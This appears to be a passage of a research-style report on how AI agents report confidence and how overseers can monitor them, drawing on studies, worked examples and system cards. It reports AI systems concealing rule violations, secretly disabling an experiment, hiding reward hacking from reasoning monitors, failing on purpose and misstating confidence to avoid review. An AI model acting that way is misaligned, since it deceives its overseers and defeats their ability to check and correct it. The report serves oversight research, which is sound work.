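Expressing doubt can make people trust right and wrong answers less by the same amount. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedging lowered people's acceptance of answers without improving their accuracy. The wording matters too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more effectively than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but...".

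Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed displays of uncertainty work better. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw it for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

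| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The word-by-word display made people agree with the AI more often. The step-by-step display reduced independent checking: people opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty information, and they searched the web less. This is worrying for a tool meant to direct an overseer's attention. People may have felt that the display had already done the checking for them. The word scores came from token probabilities and the others from the model's own statements, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the level of detail from that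 of the scores' source.

Explanations have not reliably solved the problem either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, while their confidence rose. The researchers had told them the AI's past accuracy was about 76%. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining the AI's uncertainty did not change how much people said they relied on it.

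A record of an agent's past results may help overseers more than its stated confidence alone. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites Rechkemmer and Yin's finding that people's acceptance of an AI's advice depends more on the accuracy they observe than on the confidence it states. An overseer's display could therefore show both, for example that the agent succeeded in 61% of the last 200 tasks to which it gave 90% confidence.

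### When a less accurate agent is more useful

If people do use confidence well, discrimination can matter more than accuracy. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, analyse a person who sees an AI's answer and confidence, and accepts the answer only when it is more likely to be right than the person's own. The joint accuracy is

a(1 − u) + h[au + (1 − a)v]

where a is the AI's accuracy, h is the person's accuracy, and u and v are the shares of the AI's right and wrong answers that the person overrides. The table applies their model to a person who is right 60% of the time and works with one of two invented agents.

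| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 65% | 70% |
| AUROC of its confidence | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Right answers the person overrides | 19% | 8% |
| Wrong answers the person overrides | 72% | 15% |
| Joint accuracy | 75% | 70% |

Agent C makes more mistakes than agent D, but its confidence reports let the person catch most of them. Agent D's reports barely help the person find errors, so the person and agent D together do about as well as agent D alone.

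Li and Steyvers tested the theory on 110 people, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which colour was most common. An AI assistant gave each person an answer and a confidence score, and its accuracy and discrimination varied between participants. Better discrimination improved people's decisions, and a less accurate assistant was sometimes more helpful if it had better discrimination.

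The gain depends on the person doing better than the AI where the AI is unsure. Agent C is right on only about a third of the answers that the person overrides. If the person also got only a third of those right, joint accuracy would fall back to 65%. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment in which showing the AI's confidence did not improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. An overseer who knows less than the agent can still benefit from a warning, but only by doing something other than guessing, such as running a test, asking an expert or stopping the action.

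### Stated, written and internal evidence

An overseer may have up to three kinds of evidence about what an agent expects: the agent's stated confidence, any reasoning it writes out before acting, and readings of its activations from a separate monitor.

| Evidence | What it can add | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A number that works with any model and is easy to rank | The agent may be overconfident or gain from a false report |
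| Written reasoning | Why the agent chose an action, and which rules it considered | The agent may leave things out, and training can change what it writes |
| Monitor on activations | Signs of failure that the agent doesn't write down | It needs access to the model, and may stop working on new tasks |

Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 actions fail. The agent states high confidence in 90% of its successes and 70% of its failures, while a monitor flags 20% of the successes and 60% of the failures. If the agent and the monitor err independently, the results are as follows.

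| Stated confidence | Monitor | Actions | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | No flag | 676 | 4% |
| High | Flag | 204 | 21% |
| Low | No flag | 84 | 14% |
| Low | Flag | 36 | 50% |

When the agent is confident in an action, the action is about five times as likely to fail if the monitor flags it than if it doesn't. In this example, the disagreement between the agent's confidence and the monitor's flag adds no information beyond the two readings themselves. If the agent hid problems, the disagreement would itself be a warning, because failures with both high stated confidence and a flag would be more common than independent errors could explain.

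Evidence that hidden problems can be found when a model's output disagrees with its reasoning or activations comes mostly from individual cases. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a forum post, describes an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 that received an unexpected response from a tool. In its written reasoning, the agent recognized that a rule applied and that it could comply by refusing. It broke the rule anyway and concealed this from the user. Comparing the final answer with the reasoning exposed the violation, which the answer alone would not have revealed. Researchers have also seen activations disagree with output. After an injection, Qwen's middle layers favoured "yes", but the model answered "no". Neither case shows how often a disagreement would be a false alarm in ordinary work.

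Written reasoning may become less available as models change. A September 2026 TechCrunch report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), said that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. Marcus objects in *Red Alert* (2026) that models are harder to monitor when they reveal less of their thinking. Overseers of such models would have to rely more on activations, which outsiders usually can't read.

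### How training can spoil a report

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative without removing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any released model.

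| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | up 26% |
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

An overseer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as their signs did, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run in which Google hid the reasoning from the grader, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This suggests that the penalty, rather than training in general, made the model mention them less often.

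The same pressure can distort stated confidence. If developers penalize an agent for admitting doubt, training can teach it to stop admitting doubt even when the reasons for doubt remain.

OpenAI has tried to avoid this by rewarding honesty separately. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues had a model complete a task and then write a "confession", an account of whether it had followed its instructions. A grader scored the confession only for honesty, and that score did not affect the reward for the task. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1. Under a penalty like the one in Google's run, mentioning the shortcut might reduce the reward to 0, so the model would get a higher reward by not mentioning it. With a separate reward for honesty, the model keeps the 1 whether or not it confesses, and gets more if it is honest. In OpenAI's tests, the model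 usually admitted its misbehaviour. The two rewards would no longer be separate if developers later used confessions to penalize the actions they describe.

### Learning to predict the grader

Rewarding honesty also requires a grader that can recognize an honest answer. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a limit on what such feedback can achieve. Latent knowledge here means what an agent knows about facts that its developers can't observe.

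Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If every training label is right, the agent could learn to report either whether the code works or what the engineer would conclude, and both policies would score perfectly in training. They differ only later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The second agent approves this code even though it has detected the faults. Friedl and colleagues call this kind of agent an evaluation simulator.

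They prove two results about agents that respond optimally to any change in their environment:

- If the grader makes mistakes in training and the agent can learn to predict them, every such agent becomes an evaluation simulator.
- If the grader makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

The second result assumes that the training method has no preference among agents that perform optimally in training. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator receive the same feedback, so such a method could produce either. The result doesn't show that honest agents are impossible, or even unlikely. It might not apply to a method that favoured honest agents for some other reason, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to provide feedback. They also assume that the agent and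 its developers describe the world with the same variables. Without that assumption, it might not be clear what an honest answer would be.

Their definition of honesty concerns an agent's best guess, not its stated probability, but confidence reports can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose reviewers approve 95% of patches of a certain kind, but only 60% of those patches work. An agent trained on the reviewers' verdicts might report 95% confidence because it has learned to predict approval rather than whether a patch works. If the developers then checked its calibration against the same reviewers, they would find no error. To find it, they would need evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers' judgement, such as whether the patches later caused faults.

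### Reporting doubt or certainty for advantage

An agent may gain by understating its confidence to get out of work or by overstating it to avoid review. Suppose an agent earns 1 for success plus the Brier reward at equal weight, but loses 0.2 whenever it reports less than 70% confidence, because a reviewer then delays its task. If its real chance of success, p, is below 70%, it can avoid the penalty by reporting exactly 70%, which lowers its expected Brier reward by (0.7 − p)². The agent gains whenever that amount is less than 0.2, so it would report 70% for any real chance between about 25% and 70%.

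Giving the Brier reward more weight would discourage agents from exaggerating their confidence to avoid review, but a weight above 1 can reward an agent for failing on purpose. It is safer to make the penalty for review small or leave it out of the agent's reward. With a penalty of 0.01, only agents whose real chance of success is between 60% and 70% would exaggerate.

There is experimental evidence that training can make a model appear less capable than it is. Damani and colleagues' model, trained with the Brier reward alone, learned to fail on purpose and report zero confidence. That confidence was accurate for the answers the model gave, but would have misled anyone who took it as a measure of what the model could do.

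The evidence that AI agents avoid review concerns hidden actions more than false confidence. Anthropic describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment, secretly disabled part of it, let the run appear successful and disclosed this only when asked directly. An overseer may therefore learn more from a specific question, such as "Did you change anything you were not asked to change?", than from a general confidence score.

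Models also overstate their certainty without any apparent strategy. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. In another study it cites, models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when an overseer may need that information most. To distinguish strategy from habit, a developer could give an agent the same tasks under two rules: low confidence leads to a review under the first and has no consequences under the second. If the agent stated higher confidence under the first rule, it would probably be responding to the prospect of review.

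### What developers disclose

Developers publish some evidence about doubt and honesty in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (2025) included results on SimpleQA's factual questions that show why abstention needs its own figure:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

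The newer model was right 46% of the time when it answered, compared with 24% for the older o4-mini, even though o4-mini's overall accuracy was slightly higher.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers deliberate underperformance in its chapter on dangerous capabilities, and cheating and overreach in its alignment assessment. Dragan and Popa report that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. These tests bear on whether overseers can trust the model's reports, which a calibration score on factual questions does not measure.

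To plan how much to review, an overseer needs to know how often an agent acts badly on the overseer's own kind of task and how well its confidence ranks those actions. Faisal reports that reward hacking rates in Gray Swan's test, which used 25 scenarios in 11 environments, ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Out of 1,000 actions, eight would be bad at the lowest rate and 628 at the highest. Checking 50 actions at random would usually find none of the eight, but about 31 of the 628.
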